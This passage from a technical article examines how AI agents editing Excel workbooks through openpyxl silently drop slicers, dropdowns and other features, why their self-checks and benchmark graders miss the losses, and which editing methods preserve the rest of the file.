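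| Matching the file extension protects a macro workbook | The script also needs `keep_vba`; otherwise Excel refuses to open the new .xlsm file |
| Writing into a merged range can silently unmerge it | All cells but the top-left one are read-only, so the script should stop with an error |
| The next Power Query refresh will overwrite what Cowork wrote | openpyxl has no code for reading the query, so after a save there is probably nothing left to refresh |

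The first two rows matter most because a user who believes them will tell Cowork to avoid the chart's data and the dropdown's cells, and then feel safe. Neither instruction changes what openpyxl drops. The list also omits text boxes, slicers and form buttons, which openpyxl loses more reliably than most of the items it includes.

Tommyguy's general advice to keep a backup until the work is finished, then open the result in Excel and look at it, is much sounder. But looking can miss a lost feature. For example, if no item is over budget this month, the status column looks the same with or without its red formatting rule.

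### Why an agent doesn't notice

For a quick look at a workbook, Anthropic suggests markitdown, which converts each sheet to text, and Kortix suggests a similar converter. The text includes the travel row and its twelve figures, but not the dropdown in the cost-centre cell or the slicer on the second sheet. An agent that has seen only this text before editing is unlikely to notice if its edit removes either feature.

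Next, the agent checks its own work by reading back what it wrote. For the budget, a script in this style might be:

```python
wb = openpyxl.load_workbook("budget.xlsm", keep_vba=True)
wb["Main"]["E5"] = 1400
wb.save("budget.xlsm")

check = openpyxl.load_workbook("budget.xlsm", keep_vba=True)
assert check["Main"]["E5"].value == 1400
print("OK")
```

A script that checks an edit can print "OK" even when the workbook has lost its dropdown and slicer. Chen and colleagues gave a check of this kind to the model that produced their training examples, and Nous Research tells agents to reread the edited range after a change. In *EfficientSkill*, Shah, Badhe and colleagues (2026) had an optimiser write and then shorten skills for several models. On spreadsheet tasks, the agents settled into a similar routine of inspecting the file, computing and verifying the answer, and submitting it, and Claude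 Opus 5.5 finished 93% of its runs in three turns.

The optimiser cut the skill for that model from 1,521 words to 785, and the model still passed 88.6% of tasks. The graders compared only cell values, so an instruction to look for slicers would have made the skill longer without raising the score. This kind of pruning would tend to remove such an instruction.

The second common check is for formula errors. Anthropic's `recalc.py` recalculates the workbook, counts errors such as `#REF!` and lists up to 100 affected cells for each type. Missing charts and dropdowns don't produce these errors, so if the budget had no link to last year's file, the script would report success despite these losses. Flattening makes the check easier to pass, because a cell that contains a plain number has no formula to produce an error. The script does report the total number of formulas, but an agent could detect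 flattening from that total only if it had counted the formulas in the original. Anthropic cautions that a clean result doesn't prove the formulas are right, but this warning is also about numbers, not lost features.

openpyxl's warning about extensions could help, if the agent sees it. In HybridCUA, the agent receives both the normal output and the error output of its commands, although Chen and colleagues cut the output to 1,000 characters per step in training. They also subtracted points when a command failed. A script that prints a warning and then finishes hasn't failed, so it earned the same as one that ran without any message.

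The warning appears when openpyxl loads a workbook that contains the extension. Saving removes the extension, so if the agent then checks the saved file in a separate script, no warning appears. An agent could easily conclude from this that the problem has gone away.

Looking at the sheet would catch some losses. The model that produced HybridCUA's training examples could see screenshots, but it was instructed not to reopen LibreOffice after editing the file on disk, which kept LibreOffice from overwriting the new version with an old one. If the workbook was already open, though, the screenshots would still show the old sheet, with nothing missing. Nous Research suggests converting the workbook to PDF for a full visual check. That would reveal a missing text box, but it wouldn't show whether the budget's dropdown and macro still work.

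### What "change the March travel figure" asks for

The sensible reading of this request is to change the number, let everything that depends on it update, and leave the rest alone. A colleague making the change in Excel would be puzzled to hear that keeping the slicer required a separate instruction.

Leaving the rest alone still allows changes that follow from the edit, so the new file need not match the old one byte for byte. The year's total should rise to 14,400, and the March column in the chart should grow. An agent that froze the chart at its old height would misunderstand the request as badly as one that deleted it.

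Anthropic already applies this reading to part of the workbook. Its agents have to match a file's conventions and leave existing formulas untouched, whether or not the user mentions them. A user who cares about the font of a heading probably also cares about the dropdown below it. The requirements probably cover fonts and formulas but not dropdowns because a script can easily control fonts and formulas through openpyxl, while nobody notices a dropdown until it fails.

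An agent can keep a workbook's features without knowing which ones matter to people. It needs permission only to remove a feature, and has to ask only if its method can't keep the feature and no better method is available. Asking about every chart, slicer and button would make delegation pointless, because the user could type the number into Excel in the time it took to answer. For the budget, the agent would tell the user once, before saving, that this way of editing would remove the slicer and the cost-centre dropdown.

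Tommyguy tried two ways of dividing this work. The first was to describe every workbook in detail in advance and point out each dynamic element to Cowork. That is reasonable for a portfolio updated monthly, because the description can be reused, but it is far too much work for changing a single figure. It also relies on the user to know what is in the file, and the person who asks for the March correction may not have built the budget.

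The second was a rule for new stock symbols, because the live stock prices would break if Cowork inserted a row. When a monthly download contained a new symbol, Cowork had to stop, name the symbol and say where it belonged. Tommyguy then added the row in Excel and told Cowork to continue. In most months the update runs without interruption, and when Cowork does stop, it is so the user can prevent a specific loss.

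Some requests imply that the user accepts losing workbook features. Anyone who asks for "just the figures as a CSV" has given up the chart, and anyone who asks for a pivot table as fixed values wants it flattened. "Clean up this sheet" is harder to interpret because one person may need a dropdown that another considers clutter, so it is worth interrupting the user to ask.

An agent also has to decide which losses to mention. openpyxl renames the budget's chart to "Chart 1", which most users would not want to hear about unless a macro refers to the chart by its old name. Users would overlook the missing slicer in a list of forty small differences, so an agent should probably report changes to what somebody can see or use on the sheet, and to anything that a macro or formula depends on.

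Kortix tells agents not to mention which library produced a file, and to leave out implementation details unless the user asks for them. This is reasonable as a style rule, since the name "openpyxl" would mean little to most users, but an agent could easily treat a dropped slicer as an implementation detail and not report it. The user then wouldn't know to ask about it.

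## Measuring what a save removed, and what the benchmarks of 2026 check

An agent that reads back the March figure and prints "OK" has checked only one cell. Checking the rest of the budget requires comparing the saved file with the original, so the agent or its user needs to keep a copy before the edit. openpyxl is unsuitable for this comparison because it would find no slicers in either file and therefore no difference. Python's standard library can instead open both files as ZIP archives and parse the XML.

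### Comparing the two archives

The comparison starts with a list of the parts in each archive. Matching parts by name is unreliable, because openpyxl renumbers charts and may save Excel's `chart3.xml` as `chart1.xml`. It is safer to follow the relationships from the workbook part and identify each part by its type and the route to it, for example "the chart in the drawing on `Main`".

A part counts as lost if no relationship points to it, even if its file is still in the archive. A relationship can also point to a part that is missing, which may be how half of Yee's sheets lost their radio buttons.

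A short script can count the relationships of each type and print those that became fewer:

```python
import zipfile
from collections import Counter
from xml.etree import ElementTree as ET

def links(path):
    found = Counter()
    with zipfile.ZipFile(path) as archive:
        for name in archive.namelist():
            if name.endswith(".rels"):
                for link in ET.fromstring(archive.read(name)):
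                    found[link.get("Type").rsplit("/", 1)[-1]] += 1
    return found

print(links("original.xlsm") - links("budget.xlsm"))
```

For the budget, the output should include a slicer, a slicer cache, the drawing that positioned the slicer, and the chart's style and colour parts. The dropdown has no part of its own, so this script can't find it. The next step is to count the features inside each sheet's XML, counting rules in the original form separately from those in the extension list.

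The table below is a prediction from the code of openpyxl 3.1 with `keep_vba` on, not the result of a test. It assumes Excel stored the "over budget" rule in the original form.

| Where | Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Main` | Charts | 1 | 1 |
| `Main` | Dropdown rules in the extension list | 1 | **0** |
| `Main` | Conditional formats in the original form | 1 | 1 |
| `Main` | Macro buttons | 1 | 1 |
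| `Main` | Entries in the extension list | 1 | **0** |
| Pivot table's sheet | Pivot tables | 1 | 1 |
| Pivot table's sheet | Slicers | 1 | **0** |
| Pivot table's sheet | Entries in the extension list | 1 | **0** |
| Whole workbook | Pivot caches | 1 | 1 |
| Whole workbook | Slicer caches | 1 | **0** |
| Whole workbook | Macro projects | 1 | 1 |
| Whole workbook | Named ranges | 1 | 1 |
| Whole workbook | Links to other files | 1 | 1 |

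The department has lost two features, the dropdown and the slicer. The other zeros in the table are for the extension entries and the cache that belonged to those features.

The last step is to compare the properties of the features that survived: the chart's title, colours and data ranges, the pivot table's source and filters, the addresses the defined names refer to, and the text of each formula. Comparing cached values doesn't help, because openpyxl doesn't save them, so every formula cell would look changed.

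This comparison shows what is missing but not whether openpyxl or the agent's own code removed it. To find out, one can load the original with the same openpyxl version and options the agent used, save it under a new name without editing it, and compare this copy with the original. If the slicer is missing from the copy, openpyxl dropped it. If the chart is in the copy but not in the agent's file, the agent's code removed it, perhaps by replacing the whole sheet through pandas.

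### Harmless differences, and losses that a count misses

Comparing the raw bytes would show changes in almost every part, but most are harmless, such as new part names, new relationship IDs and reordered shared text. The script will also report the loss of `calcChain`, the part that records the order in which Excel calculates formulas, but this is harmless because Excel rebuilds it.

Counting has the opposite weakness, since it can miss changes within a feature. The table shows one chart before the save and one after, although the chart may have lost its grey plot area and the name "TravelChart".

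Sometimes the fault is that a property stayed the same when it should have changed. In the row-insertion example, `TravelByMonth` keeps its address while the figures move down a row, so comparing addresses reveals no error. To catch this, the script has to compare the contents of the cells the name refers to.

A count is also accurate only if it covers every way Excel stores a feature. Jansen and Hermans (2018), in *The use of Charts, Pivot Tables, and Array Formulas*, counted 340 workbooks with charts in EUSES, a research collection of about 4,500 spreadsheets. The researchers who assembled the collection had reported 105, because they counted only chart sheets and missed the charts embedded in ordinary worksheets. Counting only the original form of data validation would likewise miss the budget's dropdown.

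### A benchmark that checks the rest of the file

*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) presents OfficeEditBench, a set of 170 editing tasks for Excel, PowerPoint and Word files. The benchmark scores the requested change separately from whether everything else was preserved. In the easy tier, the requested change is worth 70 points out of 100, and a readable file, an intact structure and unchanged content elsewhere are worth 10 each. An output passes only if it meets every requirement.

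Codex made the requested change in all 50 easy tasks but passed only 42. In all eight failures, the file was a workbook and a hidden sheet called `Lists` had become visible. WorkBuddy and Doubao, the other two products in the test, passed those eight tasks, so the fault was avoidable. Wu and Wu did not trace its cause. They caution that a visible list doesn't make a workbook unusable, which is fair, but it does let staff edit the cost centres more easily, which the department might not want.

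In the medium tier, 45 of WorkBuddy's outputs met every requirement for the requested change, but eight of those still failed. Five of Codex's 49 such outputs also failed. None of the three products passed any of the 50 hard tasks, which each involve a workbook, a presentation and a document. On those tasks, the products also fell short on the requested changes, so preservation wasn't the only obstacle.

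In one medium task, WorkBuddy replaced an `AVERAGE` formula with a constant, according to the person who ran it. The output had the right number, but the cell no longer updated when its source data changed.

The structural check for the easy workbooks comes close to the procedure above. It covers:

- the order of the sheets and whether they are hidden
- frozen panes and merged cells
- tables
- the number of charts and images
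- hidden rows and columns

The structural check's list does not include dropdowns, conditional formats, slicers, names or macros. An agent that removed the budget's slicer and dropdown would probably pass the check, but one that unhid a sheet would fail.

OfficeEditBench may also reject good edits over harmless differences. WorkBuddy failed five of the ten easy Word tasks, and its operator blamed renumbered style identifiers. The stored results don't include the identifiers, so Wu and Wu could neither confirm this nor rule out real damage. They propose a separate set of harmlessly renumbered test files to measure how often their checks reject a good edit.

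The Chinese benchmark *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 office tasks that took people 2.32 hours on average. Its grading programs add points for each requirement an agent meets and subtract points for unintended damage that the user would have to repair. The best model tested scored 17.91, compared with 27.79 for people. Each task has its own list of criteria, so an agent would lose points for a missing dropdown only if that task's list covered it.

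### What SpreadsheetBench 2 grades

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers larger workbooks than either of these, but it mostly grades cells. Finance professionals built its 321 tasks from company filings and other business data. The average workbook has 11.8 sheets, and the average task requires changes to 593.5 cells. The agent works in a container with pandas, openpyxl and LibreOffice.

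The graders compare the output with a reference workbook and calculate two scores. "Modification" is the share of cells needing a change that ended up with the right value. For "Accuracy", a task counts only if every cell in the workbook matches the reference, including those the agent had no reason to change. For chart tasks, an AI model judges the finished chart against a list of criteria.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best accuracy in every category:

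| Category | Tasks | Average sheets | Modification | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing templates | 97 | 1.2 | 91.97% | 52.58% |
| Financial modelling | 100 | 15.3 | 89.69% | 34.00% |
| Debugging | 100 | 21.1 | 50.38% | 12.00% |
| Charts and pivot summaries | 24 | 1.7 | – | 62.50% of criteria |

Its overall accuracy was 34.89%, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 26.79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 23.68%. These models date from around the start of 2026, so newer ones probably score higher. The grading rules are more relevant here than the scores.

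Unrequested changes do lower the score if they affect cells. In one debugging task, the agent had to correct inconsistent font colours, but it also changed a value from -0.3 to 0.3. An agent that makes even one such change loses the whole point for accuracy, though its modification score doesn't change unless the affected cell was one that needed changing. The gap between the modification score (89.69%) and accuracy (34.00%) in financial modelling can't be used to estimate how common stray changes are, because an error in one of the requested cells also loses the whole point for accuracy.

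Zhu and colleagues describe no check for existing charts, dropdowns, conditional formats or macros. They instruct the agent to leave filled cells alone unless the task requires a change, and to preserve the original formatting "as much as possible". The grading probably covers font colours in tasks that involve them. But if an openpyxl save removed a slicer from one of these workbooks, the agent could still get full marks as long as the cells matched.

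The chart tasks don't fill this gap. In the one set of criteria that Zhu and colleagues print in full, all 24 items concern the new chart: its title, axes, colours and numbers. An agent could delete another chart in the same workbook without failing any of them. (Elsewhere in these tasks, an agent wrote a chart's XML into the archive by hand and the graders found no chart at all.)

The same omission affects the comparison with commercial products. Zhu and colleagues had people test four spreadsheet products, including Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel, on 30 of the tasks. The products did no better than the models in the container, and the best, Claude for Excel, reached 15.4%. A product that makes its changes through Excel should keep the slicer and the dropdown, but this test doesn't score that.

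### Reference files that openpyxl has already saved

Most of these benchmarks need reference files, and how they are made can hide a loss. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated method to produce 32,112 training tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen. For each task, an AI agent writes one script that sets up the starting state and another that produces the finished state. A separate agent writes the grading script. The method accepts a task only if the finished state scores 1.0 and the starting state scores 0.

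The instructions for spreadsheet tasks include a list of "bitter lessons" from development. One is that the agent should never rebuild the finished workbook from scratch. It should copy the starting file and modify the copy with openpyxl, because this "preserves metadata, print settings, and other invisible properties". Another is that openpyxl can read and preserve pivot tables but can't create them, so the agent should start from a template that already has one.

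Copying the workbook preserves more than rebuilding it, but the copy is identical to the original only until openpyxl saves it. A dropdown stored in the starting workbook's extension list would be missing from the finished workbook.

Any loss caused by openpyxl would therefore also be in the reference, though Wang and colleagues report no such case. An agent that used openpyxl would lose the same dropdown and match the reference. The grading script couldn't easily check for the dropdown either. The finished state has to score 1.0, so a script that deducted points for a missing dropdown would fail its own reference and would have to be rewritten. If the script also reads workbooks with openpyxl, as the instructions suggest, it can't detect such a dropdown at all.

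This may seldom happen in practice, because the starting workbooks often come from openpyxl too, and a file that openpyxl created has no slicers or extension dropdowns to lose. More likely, an agent trains on thousands of spreadsheet exercises in which these features never occur, so it is never rewarded for protecting them. The training otherwise works well. It raised the larger of two models from 62.2% to 72.6% on the OSWorld-Verified benchmark, and LibreOffice's spreadsheet program was among the areas where the smaller model improved most.

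### Errors by a model and losses by a library

A widely applicable figure for the damage AI does to documents comes from a test that included no workbooks. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of text files from 52 fields of work. The files include accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and Python code.

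Its design needs no reference files because each edit comes with an instruction that reverses it. For example, a model splits a ledger into one file per expense category, then merges the files in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result has the same content as the original. Laban and colleagues chained ten such pairs (20 interactions) and measured how much of the original content was still correct at the end.

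On average, the models had degraded half of the content by then. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had degraded about 25%. Python was the only field in which most models kept at least 98% of the content. About 80% of the damage came from occasional steps in which a file lost 10 points or more at once.

These errors come from the model, which in the main test receives the files as text and writes them out again without a file library. A model may skip a transaction or copy an amount wrongly, and another run may make errors in different places. The damage grew with file length and the number of interactions.

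A library loss, by contrast, doesn't depend on which model wrote the script. openpyxl drops the budget's slicer every time. Most of the damage happens on the first save, because there is no slicer left to remove on the second. A better model won't change what openpyxl can represent, but it may know to use another method.

So the 25% can't be used to estimate what happens to a workbook. An agent that changes one cell through openpyxl doesn't retype the others, so it is much less likely to corrupt their values. Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models with tools for reading and writing files and running code. The results were 6 points worse on average, but the models still often wrote out whole files, and a short program can't solve the tasks they were given.

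Their analysis uses the same idea as the workbook comparison. They counted the elements of each document, such as the ingredients of a recipe, before and after a pair of edits. They classed any drop in the count as deletion and the remaining damage as corruption. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly corrupted it. In a workbook, deletion corresponds to dropped features and corruption to altered ones. For both documents and workbooks, counting reveals only the deletions.

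### How often a save removes something

No research paper seems to take a sample of real workbooks, save them with openpyxl and count the lost features. The closest result to a rate is probably Wu and Wu's for Codex, which was eight newly visible sheets in 20 easy workbook tasks. It covers one kind of change, in workbooks they prepared for the test.

Several studies show how common the features are. *Spreadsheets in Financial Departments* (McDaid, MacRuairi and colleagues, 2011) reports a scan of about 65,000 workbooks on the servers of a public body and a food wholesaler. *Back to the Future* (Uniyal, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which builds a benchmark for creating charts, pivot tables and similar objects, counts features in two research collections, one from the energy company Enron and the other, FUSE, from a public web archive. The table gives the share of workbooks with each feature;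 a dash means the study gives no figure.

| Feature | Public body | Wholesaler | Enron | FUSE | EUSES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links to other files | 26% | 17% | – | – | – |
| Charts | – | – | 10.6% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Macros | 4.7% | 3.3% | – | – | – |
| Pivot tables | 2.7% | 4% | 1.6% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Conditional formats | – | – | 3.0% | 0.5% | – |
| Data validation | – | – | 0.5% | 0.8% | – |

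The EUSES figures are from Jansen and Hermans, whose separate count for Enron gave almost the same shares of charts and pivot tables. FUSE's figures are low for nearly everything, and fewer than 5% of its workbooks contain a formula, so it is weak evidence about files that people use for calculations.

Links to other files are by far the most common feature in the table. They are at risk when a workbook is recalculated in LibreOffice after an openpyxl save, which could affect about one in five workbooks in these two finance departments. However, McDaid and colleagues found that many of the links were already broken, so users would not miss them.

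The table can't be used to answer the question for the features that openpyxl drops most reliably, because the workbooks come from versions of Excel without slicers or extension-list dropdowns. The finance departments were using Office 2003 and 2007, and the Enron files are older still. Uniyal and colleagues also looked for sparklines and found none, as expected in collections this old. They left data validation out of their benchmark because they regard it as a constraint on input rather than analysis.

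Averages over whole servers may also understate the risk to the files that people give agents. Dropdowns and macros are more likely in a budget that a department updates every month than in a list that somebody saved once and forgot.

Someone could easily measure what a save removes by loading each workbook in a collection, saving it without editing it and running the comparison described above. But a suitable collection is hard to find. Many of the Enron files are in the older .xls format, which openpyxl can't read, and converting them first might also remove features.

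## Ways to edit that leave the rest of the file alone

An agent can change the March travel figure and keep the slicer and the dropdown, as long as the workbook doesn't pass through openpyxl's object model. It can edit one worksheet's XML and copy everything else unchanged, use a library that does the copying, or have Excel make the change.

### Changing one number in the XML

Helfer, the user whose charts changed colour, wanted openpyxl to replace only the changed parts and copy the others. An agent can do this part-level editing without openpyxl, using Python's standard library.

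The agent first has to find the right part. `xl/workbook.xml` lists the sheet `Main` with a relationship ID, and the workbook's relationships give the file name for that ID. For the budget it might be `xl/worksheets/sheet1.xml`, but guessing is risky because the file numbers need not follow the order of the tabs. The travel row in that file includes these two cells:

```xml
<c r="E5" s="12"><v>1000</v></c>
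<c r="O5" s="13"><f>SUM(C5:N5)</f><v>14000</v></c>
```

E5 is the March figure and O5 is the year's total. The `s` attribute gives the number of the cell's format, which the edit should leave alone. This script changes the March figure and copies every other file in the archive:

```python
import zipfile

old = b'<c r="E5" s="12"><v>1000</v></c>'
new = b'<c r="E5" s="12"><v>1400</v></c>'

with zipfile.ZipFile("budget.xlsm") as source, \
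     zipfile.ZipFile("budget-new.xlsm", "w") as target:
    for item in source.infolist():
        data = source.read(item.filename)
        if item.filename == "xl/worksheets/sheet1.xml":
            assert data.count(old) == 1
            data = data.replace(old, new)
        target.writestr(item, data)
```

The `assert` line stops the script unless the cell occurs exactly once. The script copies the slicer, pivot cache, chart and macro to the new file unchanged. The dropdown's extension list is in the worksheet part that the script edits, but the dropdown survives because the script changes only one digit there. A digital signature on the macro should also stay valid, since the script copies the relationship that points to it.

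Replacing text is safer here than parsing the XML and writing it back. Excel lists several namespace prefixes in an attribute at the top of a worksheet. When a script rewrites the sheet with ElementTree, Python's built-in XML module, ElementTree drops the declarations of unused prefixes. The attribute still lists those prefixes, so Excel may report a damaged file.

Text cells need more care. The cost centre in the travel row might be `<c r="B5" s="4" t="s"><v>17</v></c>`, where `t="s"` means that 17 is the position of an entry in the shared text. If the agent changes that entry from "Sales" to "Research", every other cell that uses it changes too. The agent should instead replace 17 with the position of an existing "Research" entry, or write the text into the cell as an inline string.

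The total in O5 is a harder problem. The cell still has the cached value 14,000, and Excel will probably display it beside the new March figure, because Excel doesn't normally recalculate the whole workbook on opening. The agent can force a recalculation by setting `fullCalcOnLoad="1"` in the calculation settings in `xl/workbook.xml`.

That setting doesn't help programs that read only stored values. After an openpyxl save, pandas would find no total, which somebody would probably notice, but after this edit it would find 14,000, which looks plausible. The agent could change the stored value in O5 to 14,400 itself, but it would also have to correct the stored value of every other formula that depends on March travel, on every sheet.

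Danial A. writes in *How Do LLMs Work With Excel Files?* that models often work out such results in Python, and recommends using LibreOffice instead. A script can make LibreOffice recalculate a workbook by converting it from .xlsx to .xlsx. Keeping the converted file would defeat the purpose of part-level editing, because LibreOffice writes the whole workbook from its own object model. But the agent can convert a throwaway copy, read the new results from it and put them into the real file's `<v>` elements. The link to last year's file should cause less trouble here than after an openpyxl save, because its cell still has the cached 48,200.

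### Two agents that edited the XML themselves

Writing cached values into the XML can go wrong. In *SKILLFLOW*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that write and revise their own skills while working through a series of similar tasks. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to fill a workbook about hospital beds with formulas. It wrote them with openpyxl, which left them without cached values, so the agent added the results to the worksheet's XML. It then patched the file again to repair some labels. When it checked the workbook, numbers had replaced some of the formulas.

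The agent noticed that its patches had flattened the formulas, so it started again from the original workbook. It could do this only because it had saved its work under a different name. All 167 formula cells in the final file had both a formula and a cached value.

The agent then recorded a rule in its skill that a script should patch the XML only once, because repeated patches can turn formulas into plain values. This is probably the wrong lesson, since it's more likely that one of the patches replaced whole cells. Repacking an archive doesn't delete formulas, and a script that changes only `<v>` can run any number of times without affecting `<f>`.

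The script saved with the skill could also write results to the wrong sheet. It takes formulas from whichever sheet was active at the last save, but always writes the results to `sheet1.xml`. If the workbook opens on its second sheet, the script could put that sheet's results into the first.

The agent in *SpreadsheetBench 2* whose chart the graders couldn't find was also Claude Opus 4.6. Its task was to make a sunburst chart, with rings of segments showing expenses by department, category and subcategory. The agent found that neither openpyxl nor XlsxWriter, a library for creating new workbooks, could make one. It considered nesting doughnut charts, which openpyxl supports, but decided to "build the real thing".

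In four steps, the agent unpacked the workbook, wrote the chart's XML, added the relationships and content types, and repacked the files. It checked that the archive was intact and contained the new files, but the grading program reported no chart objects in the workbook, so the task failed completely.

Zhu and colleagues think the doughnut charts would probably have earned partial credit. They may well be right about the score, but the result doesn't prove that the chart was broken. Excel stores sunburst charts in a newer kind of chart part, so a grading program that checks only for the older kind would miss even a sunburst chart made in Excel. Opening the file in Excel would have shown whether the chart worked.

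Adding a chart or inserting a row is harder than changing a number in a part that already works. A new chart needs several parts that are consistent with one another. Inserting a row is even harder, because the agent has to renumber all the cells below it and correct every formula, name, chart, dropdown and conditional format that refers to them.

Even replacing a formula with a number can cause problems. Excel can store the formula for a whole column in the first cell and have the other cells refer to it, so overwriting the first cell can break the rest. The `calcChain` part will also still list the cell as having a formula, which can make Excel offer to repair the file. The agent can avoid this by deleting `calcChain` along with its relationship and content-type entry, since Excel rebuilds it.

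The Chinese AI company MiniMax has a spreadsheet skill that lets agents analyse workbooks with pandas but, in the copy on skills.sh, requires them to make every edit to an existing file through its XML parts. The skill includes scripts for unpacking and packing the file, so the model doesn't have to write that code each time.

MiniMax justifies the rule by saying that an openpyxl round trip corrupts "VBA, pivots, sparklines". This is out of date for pivot tables, and macro code survives if `keep_vba` is on, but sparklines do disappear. The rule would also protect the budget's dropdown, which MiniMax doesn't list. In MiniMax's example, the agent adds a `SUM` formula to a cell and leaves its cached value empty, so another program still has to compute the result.

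### Libraries that copy the parts they don't change

Some libraries automatically copy the parts of the file that aren't being edited and let programmers change cells with ordinary commands. Most information about these libraries comes from their developers.

The Go library spine/xlsx preserves "unmodified parts byte-for-byte", according to its documentation on pkg.go.dev. It can't create slicers or timelines, but it keeps existing ones, including the references to them in the worksheet and workbook extension lists. It can also set a workbook to recalculate when Excel opens it.

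The library's guarantee for "unmodified" parts may not cover the budget's cost-centre dropdown, because the dropdown is in the worksheet part for `Main`, and changing the March figure modifies that part. A separate, explicit guarantee covers the slicer, but anyone who relies on the library for the dropdown should test it first.

Spine/xlsx can add and read most features but can't remove them. If the department opens a fourth cost centre and the agent adds a new validation rule to extend the dropdown's list, the old rule stays on the same cells. The developers advise rebuilding the sheet to remove a feature, but the agent could then lose everything on the sheet that it didn't know to rebuild.

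Docs.rs' *rxls 0.1.2* describes a Rust library designed to offer similar protection for .xlsx and .xlsm files, including their macro code. If editing a file would lose some of its metadata, the library lets a script read the file but not change it, so an agent would get an error instead of damaging the workbook. The version number suggests that the library is still young.

According to its vendor, losLab, HotXLS, a library for the Delphi programming language, rebuilds worksheets and styles from an object model, as openpyxl does, but also saves the extension lists it has no code for and writes them back. This is close to what Maurer and others wanted from openpyxl, and it suggests that their request was practical. However, the account comes from the vendor, and moved rows would still be a problem.

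The developer of hucre, a TypeScript library, compares it with openpyxl and others in a table that Ecosyste.ms reproduces. For charts, the entry is "Round-trip" for hucre and "15+ types" for openpyxl, which presumably means hucre keeps existing charts but can't create new ones. For other features, the table is a poorer guide to what survives a save, because it seems to list what programmers can do with each library. It gives openpyxl "Yes" for conditional formatting, although openpyxl drops the rules in extension lists, and "Read-only" for pivot tables, although openpyxl writes existing ones back.

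OfficeCLI is a command-line program that lets agents edit Office documents without Office installed. Tessl's *officecli* reproduces the program's skill, a set of instructions for agents to read the document first, then edit its elements through commands, and write raw XML only as a last resort. An agent could therefore edit a slicer through raw XML even if OfficeCLI had no command for slicers, but this doesn't guarantee that the slicer survives when the agent changes a cell with an ordinary command.

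mcp.directory's *Let AI Agents Edit Office Files (2026)* (2026) is based on running OfficeCLI on real files. It describes how the program can turn a document into an image, so that an agent can look at its own work. Like a PDF, such an image would reveal a missing chart but not a missing dropdown.

The most useful independent test covers JavaScript libraries. In *nodejs excel library comparison*, a developer put a workbook with seven data validation rules through several of them:

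| Library | What happened to the workbook |
|---|---|
| SheetJS, free version | Lost all seven rules, the drawings and most of the styles |
| ExcelJS | Corrupted the validation rules |
| xlsx-populate | Preserved everything |

The developer tested only one workbook, and didn't test hucre or any of the other libraries described above. But the results show how much libraries for the same language can differ, and that popularity doesn't indicate how well a library preserves a file, since SheetJS is by far the most downloaded of the three.

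### Having Excel make the change

In live editing, Excel opens the budget, an agent or script tells it to put 1,400 into E5, and Excel saves the file. Excel still rewrites the whole workbook, but its object model includes slicers, extension dropdowns and macros, so it keeps them. Before saving, it recalculates the total to 14,400 and redraws the chart. If the agent inserts a row, Excel adjusts defined names and formulas.

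LibreOffice doesn't offer the same protection for a file made in Excel, as the conditional format in Donkers' report showed.

From Python, the whole edit can be as short as this:

```python
import xlwings as xw

wb = xw.Book("budget.xlsm")
wb.sheets["Main"]["E5"].value = 1400
wb.save()
```

xlwings code looks much like openpyxl code, but xlwings passes the commands to a running copy of Excel. Danial A. rejects it for chatbots because they have no Excel in their environment.

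Agents can also control Excel through two Microsoft interfaces, VBA and Office.js. Uniyal and colleagues ran VBA through COM, a Windows system that lets one program control another. Office.js, a JavaScript interface for add-ins, works on more platforms than VBA but covers fewer of Excel's features.

Some developers package such access as a tool for agents. One command-line program, listed on NuGet, the package registry for .NET, offers 42 operations on cell ranges and ten on Power Query, which openpyxl has no code for. It offers only two for conditional formats, adding rules and clearing them. An agent changing the colour of one rule may therefore have to clear the rule and rebuild it, and could lose it if careless, even though Excel itself saves the file.

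### Copilot in Excel

Microsoft has built an agent, Copilot, into Excel, so office workers don't have to set up any of this themselves. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*, Copilot changes the workbook with Excel's built-in features. In edit mode, the user watches the changes appear and can stop them at any time. In plan mode, Copilot proposes the steps and waits for the user's approval.

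Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* says that users with certain subscriptions can choose between Claude and GPT models for these edits. The same model could therefore lose the budget's slicer when it writes openpyxl code in a chatbot but keep it when it works through Copilot.

Copilot has several requirements:

- a Microsoft 365 subscription that includes it
- Excel for Windows, Mac or the web, although edit mode is also reaching iPads and iPhones
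- automatic calculation switched on in the workbook
- a supported file format, which rules out the strict variant of the Office standard

On Windows and Mac, Copilot also doesn't work with files from SharePoint sites where people must check files out before editing.

A department that already pays for Excel and Copilot should probably use them for the March figure. They make less sense for a company that processes thousands of workbooks overnight on Linux servers, because it would have to license Excel and keep copies of it running just to change a few cells.

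Live editing prevents the losses caused by saving with the wrong program, but an agent working in Excel can still give a wrong command, such as one that deletes a dropdown. Microsoft suggests undoing unwanted changes or going back to an earlier version, and warns that everyone with access to the file can see Copilot's changes once the user saves them.

When a script opens a macro workbook in Excel, the macros can run, which never happens with openpyxl, so the file has to come from a trustworthy source. Excel may also stop to ask whether to update links to other files, which can stall a script that runs unattended.

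### Python, Office.js and VBA compared

In August 2026, Uniyal and colleagues compared three of these routes on their benchmark of 150 tasks, in which an agent adds formulas, charts, pivot tables or conditional formats to a workbook. The agents wrote code for openpyxl, Office.js or VBA and had up to ten turns to correct it. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed perfectly when given the shortest version of the instructions.

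| Model | Python with openpyxl | Office.js | VBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 33.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7 | 22.0 | 32.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.0 | 14.7 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 7.3 | 9.3 | 12.6 |

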